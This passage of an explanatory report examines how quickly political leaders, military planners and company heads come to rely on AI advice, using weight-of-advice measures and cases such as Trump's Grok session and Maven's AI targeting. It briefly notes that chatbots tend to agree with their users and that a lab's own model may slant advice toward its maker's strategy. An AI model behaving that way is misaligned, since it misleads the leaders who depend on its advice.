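# How quickly senior decision-makers come to rely on AI advice, and what builds their trust

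## What does it mean for a leader to rely on AI advice, and why does the delay matter?

An AI advisor is an AI system that a person asks for a judgement, forecast or recommendation on a decision that the person then makes. It is usually a large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learns from large amounts of text and answers questions in ordinary language. Senior decision-makers are people with authority over an organisation's goals and major courses of action, such as heads of government, ministers, senior commanders and planners, and chief executives. Strategic advice is advice on those goals and courses of action. AI systems can already give strategic advice, but it is much less clear how soon senior decision-makers will ask for it or how far they should believe it.

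A foreign minister might be considering a ban on machine tool exports to a rival state. If the minister asks an AI model how the rival government would respond, and the model estimates a 70% chance of retaliation within six months and gives reasons, it is providing strategic advice. If the minister asks the same model to draft the speech announcing the ban, the model is doing useful work, but the minister has already made the decision. The minister can also spot a bad speech by reading it, but can't easily tell whether a forecast is good on the day it arrives.

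An official told TIME that in December 2025 President Trump asked the chatbot Grok how Venezuelans would react if the United States seized Nicolás Maduro. InternetUA's *Трамп консультувався з Grok перед операцією із захоплення Мадуро* (2026) repeats the account.

Armed forces often use the wider term "decision-support system" for software that analyses data and suggests options while a person makes the final choice. Much of that software helps with decisions about single targets or supply routes, which are not strategic in the sense used here.

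### From a working tool to a changed decision

The adoption lag is the time between a useful tool becoming available and its regularly affecting decisions. For the minister it breaks into steps:

1. A model exists that can answer the question about the rival state usefully.
2. The minister may lawfully use it, which for secret material means an approved system on an approved network.
3. The minister, or an aide, tries it.
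4. The minister consults it regularly, on questions that matter.
5. An answer changes a decision: the minister narrows the ban, say, or postpones it.
6. The ministry builds the tool into procedure, so that every sanctions proposal carries an AI forecast and the habit survives the next reshuffle.

Leaders don't have to go through these steps in order. Anyone with a phone can try a model before a lawyer has approved it, and one striking answer can change a decision long before a leader gets into the habit of asking AI for advice.

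Scholars who study how governments use social science drew up a similar ladder a generation ago. *Climbing the Ladder of Research Utilization* (Landry, Amara and Lamari, 2001) analysed survey responses from 1,129 Canadian social scientists. The social scientists reported whether they had sent their results to practitioners, and whether the practitioners had understood the work, cited it, tried to adopt it, let it influence a choice, or applied it. They were reporting on their own influence, so their answers about the upper rungs are somewhat doubtful. The main barriers were at the bottom of the ladder, between sending nothing and sending something. A language model removes most of that barrier because its answer reaches the minister in seconds. The delays for AI advice therefore probably come higher up, where someone has to believe the answer and act on it.

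Landry and colleagues also describe an older distinction among uses of research. In instrumental use, research leads an official to a decision they would not otherwise have made. In conceptual use, it changes how the official understands the problem but not the decision. In symbolic use, the official cites research to legitimate a view. AI advice is fairly well suited to symbolic use, because a minister who has already decided on a ban can keep rephrasing the question until the model produces a paragraph that supports it. This minister uses AI often, but the advice hasn't affected the minister's decision or understanding of the problem.

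Surveys of AI use mostly don't measure whether leaders rely on its advice. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) reports the best recent survey of business leaders, which covered nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Asked about their personal use in a typical working week, about 28% of the executives said they did not use AI at all, 41% used it for up to an hour, 24% for one to five hours and 7% for longer, an average of about 1.5 hours. Among British executives, the share of non-users fell from 45% to 25% in less than a year. These figures show that most executives have tried AI and that a good number consult it weekly. But an hour spent tidying emails counts the same as an hour spent on whether to buy a competitor, so we can't tell from them whether any executive decided anything differently.

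Counts of government AI systems have the same limit. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) drew on agencies' inventories of their AI use cases, along with jobs data, official memoranda and interviews, and found that adoption was speeding up but concentrated in a handful of large agencies. An inventory entry is decent evidence that an agency permitted and tried a system, but inventories don't record whether a cabinet secretary ever changed course because of it.

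### How far advice moves a decision

Trust is an attitude, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) describes as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party, while reliance is the degree to which advice changes what a decision-maker does. A minister may trust a model but never act on its advice. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) points out that people sometimes have to rely on a system they do not much trust, as a planner might when there is no one else to ask.

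Psychologists measure reliance with a simple set-up, the judge-advisor system. A person (the judge) gives a first estimate, receives advice, and then gives a final estimate. The weight of advice is how far the person moved, as a share of the distance to the advice. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, state it as a formula, which in words is:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

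Suppose the minister first puts the chance of retaliation at 30%, the model's estimate is 70%, and the minister settles on 40%. The weight of advice is (40 − 30) ÷ (70 − 30) = 0.25, so the final figure gives a quarter of the weight to the model's estimate and three quarters to the minister's first estimate. A weight of 0 means the minister's estimate didn't change, and a weight of 1 means the minister adopted the model's. Himmelstein and Budescu report that average weights between 0.2 and 0.3 are common in such experiments. This fits the older finding of Yaniv (2004), in *Receiving Other People's Advice*, that people tend to give their own opinion more weight than the advisor's.

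Averaging this measure can hide differences between people. An average of 0.25 across four ministers might mean that all four moved a little towards the forecast, or that one adopted it entirely and three ignored it. To account for this, Himmelstein and Budescu's model has separate probabilities for declining advice, adopting it and compromising. A government would need quite different remedies for the two patterns.

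Advice can also change a leader's estimate without changing the decision. If the minister would impose the ban at any risk of retaliation below 50%, moving from 30% to 40% still leads to the ban. For choices between fixed options, researchers often measure how frequently people abandon their first answer for the machine's, which *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) calls the switch fraction.

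If the advice matches the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes more generally that nobody can infer reliance when the person and the machine agreed from the start. This is a problem for studying leaders, because they often ask for advice when they are already leaning one way. Agreeing with an AI's conclusion can also make people scrutinize its reasoning less, as *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* notes from earlier work, so advice may make a leader more confident even when the measurements don't detect any effect. The same problem applies to the question in the headline of Euronews' *Did Trump order Maduro’s kidnapping based on Grok’s advice?* (2026). To judge whether Grok's answer influenced Trump at all, one would need to know what he expected beforehand.

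### When a high weight is a good thing

It is tempting to read 0.25 as too low. That depends entirely on the advisor. As *Context of advice* puts it, equal weighting is right only when the advice is exactly as reliable as one's own first estimate. A little statistics makes this concrete. If the minister's errors and the model's are independent and neither leans systematically one way, the weight that minimises the expected squared error is

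s² ÷ (s² + a²)

where s is the typical size of the minister's errors and a that of the advisor's. Equal errors give 0.5. If the model's errors are half as large as the minister's, the best weight is 0.8; if they are twice as large, it is 0.2. Run backwards, the minister's 0.25 is correct for an advisor whose errors are about 1.7 times the minister's own. So the minister in the example may be stubborn, or may have the model's measure exactly. The weight alone cannot settle which. (Independence is a generous assumption too, since the model and the minister's staff have probably read many of the same reports.)

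Calibrated trust is trust that matches how reliable the advisor is on the kind of question asked. A model might forecast parliamentary votes well but be poor at predicting what a secretive leadership will do under pressure. A minister with calibrated trust would rely on it for the votes and be cautious about its predictions of the leadership. Trust can be too low or too high. Algorithm aversion is the rejection of machine advice that is as good as or better than the alternative. Automation bias is following machine advice when available evidence shows it to be wrong, as when the minister's own embassy reports that the rival is preparing a concession and the minister still relies on the model's 70% forecast.

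In a laboratory, the experimenter knows the right answer and can judge whether people's choices were sound. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments of this kind, 20 of which used novices as participants. A foreign minister is experienced and faces a question with no known right answer. If the minister drops the ban, nobody will learn how the rival would have responded to it. If the minister goes ahead and the rival doesn't retaliate, that does not refute the model's forecast, which gave a 30% chance of no retaliation. Only a track record can help here. It would score the advisor's past judgements against what happened, covering enough questions to check whether events given a 70% chance occurred about 70% of the time.

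### Politicians, planners and company heads

Three groups of senior decision-makers matter most for this subject, and they stand in different places on the steps above.

Political leaders have the widest authority, but their access to AI, at least during office hours, is among the more difficult. Secrecy rules and old computer systems make it harder for them to use the newest models, and almost everything else reaches them through a large staff. A minister who never opens a chatbot may still receive its forecast in a briefing, reworded by an official. Leaders are blamed publicly and personally when things go wrong, and their officials face blame too. *The AI Adoption Gap* (Vaintrob, 2025) describes US agencies and their staff as very hesitant to risk something new because they gain little from an improvement.

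Military planners work in formal staffs with set planning procedures, so they may start using a tool because they are ordered to rather than because they like it. The military also has money to spend on AI. By Vaintrob's figures, the Department of Defense accounts for 70–90% of US federal AI contracts, although these cover all kinds of software and the share spent on strategic advice could be tiny. A commander's mistake can kill people, and the commander must answer for it to superiors and perhaps to an inquiry.

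Heads of AI companies have the easiest access to AI advice of anyone, since they can use models that no outsider has seen and talk directly to the people who built them. They answer to boards, investors and courts more than to voters. They may trust AI advice too readily, because a chief executive who sells an AI advisor has commercial reasons to believe in it and to let customers see that belief.

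### What proponents hope for, and the problem of timing

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, argued in *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) that AI assistants could avert catastrophic choices by helping people understand fast-moving situations. Its *Design sketches* (2026) describes three tools in some detail, and the minister could use all of them.

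One is a forecasting service as easy to use as a search engine. It would turn the vague worry about retaliation into precise questions, look up how often comparable sanctions drew a response, search for new information, and give probabilities, with a warning where its track record is weak. Another is a scenario planner. Given the proposed ban, it would identify the main actors, simulate events hundreds of times with a "game master" program determining the effect of each move, and report where the outcomes diverge. The last is a tool that automates open-source intelligence, the analysis of public information. The minister could select a statement by the rival's trade ministry and get a page on the likely motives behind it.

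Forethought considers basic versions of the forecaster and the scenario planner already feasible, and rates current forecasting systems as comparable to strong human performers. However, trust in the two would have to develop quite differently. Users can score a forecast about next quarter once the quarter ends, but they have to wait until 2030 to find out whether a coherent scenario about that year is also accurate. Even for forecasting, Forethought concedes that past frequencies help least with some of the most important questions.

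A reader with experience of scenario planning raised a different objection in a comment on Forethought's *AI tools for strategic awareness*, a summary of the sketches. The reader argued that much of the value of scenario planning comes from putting the relevant people in a room and making them think about the future. Officials who receive four finished options from a computer may lose that skill, and miss options that only someone with inside knowledge would have raised. This seems right about workshops, but it has less force against a quick forecast for a minister who was never going to hold a workshop.

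Forethought says that trust is a central challenge for such tools, and that someone in each organisation will have to stake their reputation on adopting them. It also warns that people may trust the outputs too much and make bad decisions as a result.

The worry about delay is that AI advice may come into use too late for the decisions it could have helped with. *Using AI to enhance societal decision making*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, suggests that advanced AI might compress a century of progress into a decade, so that decisions once made over years would have to be made within months. These include decisions about AI itself, such as whether to release a dangerous model or what limits to agree with a rival power. If decision tools spread only at the market's pace, 80,000 Hours argues, they may arrive after artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI that can do most intellectual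 work as well as people), when it could be too late to use them to avoid a catastrophe. Forethought adds that when progress is rapid, even a small speed-up could allow a protective capability to arrive before the dangerous one it is meant to counter. According to Vaintrob, governments are also falling behind private firms in adopting AI at all.

80,000 Hours illustrates the lag with mRNA vaccines. Researchers had proved the underlying technology by the mid-2000s, and the COVID-19 vaccines arrived in late 2020. The comparison fits only partly, because much of that time was spent building and testing a product, whereas a minister can put the sanctions question to a capable model this afternoon. But the minister lacks a reason to give the answer a weight of 0.8 instead of 0.25. Records that could provide one take time to accumulate, and leaders may have to make decisions about advanced AI before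 then.

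## Which political leaders and company heads already ask AI for advice?

Some leaders began asking AI for advice before it had a track record. The public evidence about them comes from interviews, leaks, a few official records and a good deal of marketing. It often shows that a leader tried a chatbot, sometimes that a leader uses one regularly, and much less often that an answer changed a decision.

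### Trump and Grok

In December 2025, Elon Musk came to the Oval Office for a "clandestine" meeting at which Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok, the chatbot made by Musk's company xAI, about his presidency and his legacy. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a TIME profile published on 1 October 2026, revealed the session in a few sentences, which *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026) reproduces. Trump, who was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats that he accused of smuggling drugs, asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok described Maduro as a repressive ruler whom most of the country disliked, and predicted that many Venezuelans would "likely celebrate" if he fell. The following month, Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and celebrations broke out in the streets. Officials told TIME that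 Trump came away thinking Grok was "ingenious".

The account of the exchange rests on one unnamed person's memory of a conversation ten months earlier. Cortellessa's follow-up, *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (2026), describes the source as an official who was present. TIME gave the gist of the question and the answer, not a transcript. Bot Mutiny's *Trump Quizzed Grok on Maduro Capture Reaction, TIME Reports* (2026) points out that the profile included no response on the exchange from the White House, Musk or xAI. Trump himself has confirmed very little. Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026) reports that when reporters on Air Force One asked him in September 2026 about his personal use of AI, he said that he did use it, and when they asked how, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that."

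The session was also partly a product demonstration, because the owner of the company that makes Grok was in the room. A president who is enjoying a demonstration may not ask the questions most likely to expose the product's weaknesses.

The account doesn't show that the chatbot's answer changed Trump's decision. The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), a report by the news agency AFP, states that no evidence has emerged that the chatbot determined the operation. Trump acted after getting an encouraging answer, which suggests some influence, but the campaign against Venezuela was already months old. According to PolitiFact, American attacks on vessels off the Venezuelan coast began in September 2025 and killed more than 100 people. Trump was probably already considering a capture when he asked how people would react to one, and his generals had presumably been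 planning for it.

To show that Grok influenced Trump, one would need to know what he would have done if it had predicted riots against the Americans. The advice mattered a great deal if he would have called off the raid, but not at all if he would have rephrased the question or ignored the answer. The account fits either possibility, as well as an intermediate one in which Trump had already decided and the answer made him more comfortable with his decision.

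Some retellings claim much more than the passage in TIME, which describes one long meeting and one favourable impression. Raw Story's *'Hard to convince him to do anything'* (2026) says Trump leans heavily on Grok and close advisers worry about how much weight he gives it. It also attributes his indifference to polls on AI to his use of the chatbot, although the aide's quoted words don't mention Grok. If the official's account is right, Trump tried an AI advisor on a strategic question. It is unknown whether he regularly consults one on questions that matter.

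### What one correct prediction is worth

Trump's trust reportedly rose after the celebrations. It should have risen too, but only very slightly.

Correctly predicting that many Venezuelans would be glad to see Maduro go is weak evidence of a good advisor, because even a bad advisor who had read about the July 2024 election could have predicted it. PolitiFact reports that the opposition candidate, Edmundo González Urrutia, received about 70% of the vote. Maduro declared victory anyway, and international observers described the election as fraudulent.

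Suppose a good advisor gets a question like this right 95% of the time and a poor one 85% of the time. Someone who starts out undecided, giving each possibility a 50% chance, should then reason as follows after a correct answer:

chance that the advisor is good = 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The correct answer moves the estimate from 50% to 53%. Correct answers to harder questions provide more evidence, but the estimate still rises slowly. If a good advisor is right 90% of the time and a mediocre one 70%, one success moves the estimate to 56%, and it takes twelve in a row to reach 95%. One failure would cancel more than four of those successes.

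Even this is generous to Grok, because it assumes that both the prediction and the outcome were clear. Grok predicted that "many" people would "likely" celebrate. Venezuela has tens of millions of citizens, with millions more abroad, so it is hard to imagine an outcome that would have proved this wrong. The outcome was also unclear. TIME wrote of celebrations in the streets, while House Judiciary Democrats (2026), in a letter demanding that Trump preserve his chatbot records, describe those celebrating as Venezuelan exiles in the United States. Online, real celebrations mixed with fakes. *How an information vacuum about Maduro's capture was filled with deepfakes* (2026) describes a flood of AI-generated and misleading material after the raid, including videos of Venezuelans celebrating around the world, and names Trump and Musk among the public figures who shared such content.

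Trump reportedly questioned Grok for hours, but the public knows of only one forecast. If Grok made twenty predictions that afternoon and people remembered only this one, its success is almost no evidence of how accurate the other nineteen were.

A president needed to know much more than whether Venezuelans would celebrate on the first day, including whether the raid would succeed, who would govern afterwards and how other states would respond. A model can answer one kind of question well and another very badly, as a test by the magazine WIRED showed on the morning of the capture. Slashdot's *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro* (2026) recounts that WIRED asked the free versions of several AI services about the news, and that ChatGPT and the search service Perplexity gave answers denying it had happened. According to one answer, Maduro was still president as of late 2025.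 Neither service is Grok, so these errors don't count against Grok's forecast. But a leader impressed by a chatbot's answers about Venezuelan opinion could easily have trusted its account of that morning's events in Caracas too.

### Leaders who describe their own use

As Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson told the business newspaper *Dagens Industri* in August 2025 that he used AI tools quite often, if only for a second opinion. He would ask what others had done, and whether the government should think the complete opposite. He used ChatGPT and Le Chat, a chatbot from the French company Mistral. After the interview drew criticism, his spokesman said that he put no security-sensitive information into them and used them only to get a rough idea.

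By his own account, Kristersson consulted AI regularly, and on something close to strategy. Seeking a second opinion implies that he already had a view, like the judge in a judge-advisor experiment, who forms an opinion before receiving advice. If he had written down his view before and after each consultation, anyone could work out how much weight he gave the advice. In his remarks, he didn't identify a decision that the advice had changed.

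Asking a chatbot for the opposite view is sensible, because chatbots tend to agree with whatever their users seem to believe. But a language model can write a fluent case against almost any policy, so a persuasive counter-argument is very weak evidence that the policy is wrong. A counter-argument is most useful when it includes something a prime minister can check, such as an example of a country that tried the same reform and dropped it.

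South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published an answer from Google's Gemini that supported his side of a legal dispute, which is closer to citing an authority than to taking advice.

*New Scientist* obtained the official ChatGPT exchanges of Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, under freedom of information law and reported on them in March 2025. These records are better evidence than a politician's own account of using AI. Kyle had asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were slow to adopt AI, which podcasts he should appear on to reach a wide audience, and what several scientific terms meant. Only the first question touches on policy, and it asks for background rather than a course of action. The exchanges show how ordinary a politician's use of AI can look, though they cover only one minister, in early 2025 or before, when models were much weaker.

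The American legislators whose accounts Han collected are in a similar position. Senator Tommy Tuberville of Alabama told *The Washington Post* in August 2026 that he consults ChatGPT on long drives to learn about subjects like Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes for older and poorer Americans. Representative Anna Paulina Luna of Florida defended her staff's use of AI after a summary attached to a defence bill amendment turned out to contain text that Anthropic's Claude had generated. In Luna's case, a staff member was using the tool for drafting.

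Tuberville doesn't ask AI how to vote, but its answers could still affect his votes. A senator who learns how Medicaid works from a chatbot brings that understanding to every later vote on it. If the explanation leaves something out, the omission could influence him for years, and neither he nor anyone else would think of it as reliance on AI. Researchers call this kind of influence "conceptual use" when the source is social science. It may well be the most common way AI affects politicians at present, but that is a guess, because nobody has measured it.

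### A seat for AI in the cabinet

In June 2025 Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, prime minister of the United Arab Emirates and ruler of Dubai, announced that a National Artificial Intelligence System would become an advisory member of the country's cabinet from January 2026. It would also join the Ministerial Development Council, a body of ministers below the cabinet, and the boards of federal agencies and government companies. The system was meant to analyse decisions as ministers considered them, offer technical advice and make policy more effective.

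Making an AI system an advisory member of cabinet is formally the last step of adoption, in which an institution builds the tool into its routine. But a government can do this by decree without ministers ever getting into the habit of consulting the system or changing their minds because of it. An advisory member has no vote, so its influence depends on whether the chair asks for its analysis and whether a minister who disagrees has to explain why. The system could matter quite a lot if ministers had to explain, but without that rule its contribution could shrink to a standard paragraph at the end of each cabinet paper, which busy people would soon learn to skip.

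It is unclear what became of the UAE's plan. The starting date has passed, but we can't tell from the announcement whether ministers read what the system produces, let alone act on it. A few cabinet papers showing the system's advice, the officials' advice and the final decision side by side would settle this. Cabinets rarely publish such papers, and the UAE has no opposition parties to press for them.

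An impressive title is a poor guide to an AI system's role. Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented an AI system called Diella as a minister in September 2025. Its declared task was public procurement, so it would handle tenders and contracts, and human ministers would still decide the country's goals.

### Chief executives, with and without something to sell

Surveys offer some evidence about company heads. Most of the senior executives whom Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI for an hour a week or less. In a Gallup poll of American employees in spring 2025, 33% of leaders, defined as managers of other managers, used AI at work at least a few times a week, compared with 16% of employees who managed nobody. So people near the top don't seem to use AI less than their staff, although most of Gallup's leaders rank well below the chief executive.

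Counts of hours and days can't show whether the advice changed a decision. Companies that sell AI also publish executive surveys, some with bolder questions, but they profit from giving chief executives the impression that all their peers already rely on the product. Experiments come closer to showing whether advice changes decisions. In one, executives forecast a share price after consulting ChatGPT.

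In August 2025 Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft, posted five prompts that he said he used with Copilot, the company's AI assistant. In one, he asked whether a product was on track for its November launch, and told Copilot to check the engineering progress, the results of the pilot programme and the risks before giving a probability.

Nadella's post is both a first-hand statement and an advertisement. Microsoft had just added OpenAI's GPT-5 model to Copilot, and he was showing customers what they could do with it. Still, the prompt is a good one, because he asks for a number on a question that a chief executive cares about, and the forecast can be checked against the actual launch date. Fifty such forecasts would make a decent track record. The post included the prompts but no accuracy scores, so it is evidence that Nadella asks AI for forecasts, but not evidence of whether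 he should believe them.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said on the psychologist Adam Grant's podcast in early 2025 that he used AI in "boring" ways, such as getting through email and summarising documents. But later that year he told the economist Tyler Cowen that it would be shameful if OpenAI were not the first big company with an AI chief executive.

Altman's remark about email is the more credible description of his working day, because it doesn't help sales. His remark to Cowen expresses an ambition that is commercially convenient. Both remarks are also dated, because the models of late 2026 are far stronger than any he could have used then. He may now ask AI about matters he would have kept to himself in early 2025.

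Chief executives would be more convincing if they named a decision, said what they had intended to do before asking AI, and described at least one occasion when the advice was bad. Few do, because a company that admits to changing its strategy on a chatbot's advice risks awkward questions from shareholders if the strategy fails, and the details would help its competitors.

### Why the heads of AI laboratories should be first

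The heads of AI laboratories are probably the senior decision-makers most likely to come to rely on AI advice early. Before a foreign minister can use a new model for official work, the ministry may have to write a specification, run a competition between suppliers, sign a contract and get the system approved for its network. A laboratory head can message an engineer to get access, often months before the public can use the model. The staff who trained it can explain where it tends to fail, connect it to the company's plans and accounts, or test it on past decisions whose results are known.

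Almost nothing therefore prevents a laboratory head from getting AI advice. Any remaining delay in relying on it must come mainly from doubt about its quality, which makes laboratories the best place to see how long leaders take to trust it.

There are decent reasons for such doubt. Laboratory heads have to decide which safety research to fund, and Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, tested how well models judge proposals for it. They built 92 pairs of proposals and asked experienced researchers which proposal in each pair was better. The researchers discussed their disagreements and revised their scores, and the team kept only judgements in which the researchers reported strong confidence. The team estimated that an experienced human would agree with the resulting labels 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

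With only 92 pairs, the margin of error on the model's score is about ten percentage points either way. So 60% is clearly worse than 77% but barely distinguishable from guessing.

How much weight should a laboratory head give such an advisor? Suppose the head of research picks the proposal that experts prefer 77% of the time, the model does so 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. When the two agree, the chance that they have picked the experts' choice rises to about 83%. When they disagree, the chance that the head of research is right falls to about 69%. The model's advice should therefore never reverse the choice by itself, but a disagreement is a reason to look again. An advisor can be worth consulting even if one should never follow it against one's own expert. (If the model and the head of research make the same mistakes, their agreement is worth less than this.)

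*TASTE* measures agreement with experts, not whether the research succeeded. Experts follow fashions, and a model that disagreed with them might occasionally be right. A commenter on the LessWrong version also doubted that either the humans or the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. These are fair objections to treating the score as a measure of good judgement, but they don't help a laboratory head much, because it may take years to learn which proposal was better, and until then the experts are the only standard available.

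*IdeaTaste* (2026) tested taste by giving AI agents the research literature of four areas up to the end of 2025, having them write more than 90,000 proposals, and comparing these with the papers that human researchers in those areas published in 2026. The proposals fell well short of matching the papers. The agents were better at finding the directions a field was working on than at turning those directions into concrete approaches. Experts who reviewed the work without knowing its origin rated the AI proposals below the human papers, with the smallest gap in presentation and the largest in expected success.

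That pattern should worry a busy chief executive, who often judges a proposal by how well it reads. The result on directions is more encouraging, since senior leaders mostly choose between broad directions and specialists can work out the approach. But a model scores well on the benchmark by anticipating what the field will do next, which is not what a laboratory needs if it wants to get ahead of its field. The AI proposals whose ideas appeared in no human paper did worst with the reviewers.

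Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes AI agents that developed methods for reducing ten kinds of bad behaviour in other models. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap to perfect performance through repeated testing, while human researchers closed 20%. Anthropic acknowledges that the comparison wasn't fair, because the humans had up to eight hours each to devise a method and no chance to test and revise it. The result still suggests that a laboratory head can reasonably trust AI today on questions where a wrong answer shows up quickly and the model can try again. Deciding whether to merge with a rival or hold back a release for six months doesn't meet those conditions.

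The heads of AI labs face a further problem that other leaders don't, because their own company may have trained the model they consult. If a chief executive asks that model whether to delay the next one, its answer may reflect training documents that present the company's strategy as wise. A competitor's model would be more independent, but using it would mean revealing the company's most sensitive question to a competitor.

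### Use that nobody discloses

The public cases are a small and unusual sample. About 72% of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed used AI in a typical working week. If heads of government used it at the same rate, about 140 of the 193 member states of the United Nations would have a leader who does so. The assumption is crude, because the executives worked in four rich countries and heads of government have more staff who can use AI for them. But even if the true number were a quarter of that estimate, it would far exceed the handful of leaders whose use has become public.

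How a case becomes public also distorts the account of it. A politician who volunteers that he uses AI, as Kristersson did, will naturally describe a use that sounds harmless and modern. An official who leaks to a magazine will pick the most dramatic episode, and a chief executive with a product to promote will mention the successes. Kyle's records are probably the least flattering and the most typical, but they cover only his official use, and a minister who expects a request for records can ask the same questions on a private phone.

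The public record therefore probably understates how many leaders ask AI for advice and overstates how dramatic the results are. It also leaves out leaders who tried AI and gave up. A prime minister who used a chatbot for a month, found a serious mistake in its advice and went back to the civil service would have no reason to tell a newspaper.

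## How far have military planners come to depend on AI, and what have errors done to their trust?

Armed forces' use of AI is easier to trace than politicians', because they buy it through programmes with budgets, contracts and dates. One of the longest records is that of Project Maven, which the US Department of Defense set up in 2017 to find objects in drone video. Less than nine years later, American forces were using a system that grew out of it to draw up target lists for a war against Iran.

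### From drone video to target lists

Robert Work, the deputy defence secretary, created Maven with a memo in April 2017. Drones were recording far more video than analysts could watch, and Work wanted software to pick out people, vehicles and buildings. Jack Shanahan, an Air Force general, led a small team that bought commercial technology instead of commissioning a new system. By the end of the year, intelligence units were using the first algorithms against Islamic State. Maven avoided the usual delays because it had a narrow task and a sponsor near the top of the department.

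Google, an early supplier, decided in 2018 not to renew its contract after thousands of employees protested. Other companies carried on, notably the data firm Palantir, whose Maven Smart System put the detections on a map with other intelligence so that staff could pass a target from the analyst who found it to the unit that would fire on it.

The next obstacle was getting soldiers to use it. From 2020 the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps ran regular exercises in which soldiers used the software to find and attack targets, and engineers changed the code in response to their complaints. Emelia Probasco of Georgetown University, who studied the corps, reported in 2024 that about 20 people could do targeting work that had needed more than 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war. In 2022 the corps's commander, Michael Kurilla, took charge of US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East.

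Until the Hamas attack on Israel in October 2023, Central Command had mostly tried AI tools such as Maven in exercises. The fighting that followed led it to use them in operations, and it told Bloomberg that Maven had helped find targets for airstrikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. In November 2024 Anthropic agreed with Palantir and Amazon to offer its Claude models to American defence and intelligence agencies (Erskine and Miller, 2026, *Computer says, “war”*). On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war against Iran, Maven suggested roughly 1,000 targets using Claude, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

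Almost seven years passed between Work's memo and those airstrikes in Iraq and Syria. Claude went from a commercial agreement to use in a major war in only about fifteen months, because it joined a system that already had a contract, a secure network and trained users. A new model that inherits these from an older tool can also inherit the users' trust, which is more worrying. Officers learned to trust Maven by checking whether the objects it had marked as trucks were trucks, which is poor evidence that a list of 1,000 places to bomb is sound. Central Command's chief technology officer said in 2024 that when the command tried an AI recommendation engine in exercises, it often did worse than people at proposing the order of attack or the best weapon.

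The comparison between 20 people and 2,000 has a similar weakness, because it measures how much labour the software saves in an exercise but not whether the targets are correct. In *Maven's dawn*, an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, Shabibi (2026) found that civilian harm rose when American forces introduced AI to their targeting in Somalia, and found no evidence that the AI had reduced it. The Trump administration also loosened the rules for strikes in Somalia in 2017, so harm might well have risen without any AI. Even so, the claim that Maven makes targeting more accurate needs evidence beyond the saving in staff.

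### Campaign plans give little feedback

Targeting aids at least give their users quick feedback on some questions. An analyst can look at the video and see whether the software has marked a truck or a haystack, and photographs taken after a strike show what the missile hit. Within weeks, a unit that keeps track can collect hundreds of cases in which it knows whether the software was right.

It is harder to tell whether a plan for a whole campaign worked. War Room (2024), the online journal of the US Army War College, describes six planners at the US Army's European headquarters in the months before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Their general wanted options for placing forces along NATO's eastern flank that would reassure allies and deter Russia. The planners had little time, and sometimes only a map and their own knowledge, so their first recommendations were often best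 guesses. Russia didn't attack a NATO country, but it's unclear whether the deployments deterred it, because it may never have intended to attack.

The planners' predicament is a good reason to give them an AI advisor, since otherwise a few tired officers have to guess. The same predicament would also make it hard to show that the AI's guesses were better.

The article in War Room reports a trial of such an advisor at the War College. William Barry, who developed the system over ten years, wrote the article with Blair Wilcox, an Army strategist. Barry loaded the advisor with the readings for the first eleven lessons of the college's main course and brought it to a seminar. At first he hid it behind his laptop screen and quietly consulted it to answer questions. Some students called this unfair. In the third lesson the class demanded to see it, and for the remaining 27 of the seminar's 41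 hours it appeared on a separate monitor.

In the sixth lesson, the instructor asked the advisor for the day's three main points. It replied after about five seconds, drawing one point from the course material and two from the class discussion. While writing them on the whiteboard, the instructor noticed that the answer had left out two principles and that another point needed clarifying. The instructor could spot these problems from knowing the lesson, but a commander who asks how a rival will respond to a deployment has no such knowledge to check the answer against.

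The advisor also took part in a wargame with 23 two-star generals, who had to allocate resources in a humanitarian crisis in the Pacific. One participant asked how long a mechanised infantry battalion would take to drive from a port to its objective with no more than 20 metres between vehicles. The advisor estimated about six hours and suggested ways to make the move easier. A Marine officer then proposed a change to the plan.

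This is useful staff work, and the advice apparently changed something, but the question was mostly arithmetic. Barry and Wilcox also want planners to ask about the risk of escalation from stationing troops near an adversary's border. A correct driving time is very weak evidence that the advisor can answer that question.

The trial suggests that officers can accept an AI advisor within days if they watch a colleague benefit from it. An Apache pilot in the seminar admitted to being sceptical at first but came to see its use. The trial is much weaker evidence that officers should accept one, because there was no comparison group, nobody reported scoring the plans, and the developer was describing his own product. Barry's advisor was a hybrid system rather than a standard language model, and current models are far more capable, so we can learn little from its mistakes about what planners could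 use now.

Planners may have to use AI before there is better evidence on how well it works. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced an AI Acceleration Strategy that covers decision support from campaign planning to carrying out strikes, according to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026). An order like this can give every staff planning software, whether or not anyone has tested how good its advice is.

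### AI and the decision to go to war

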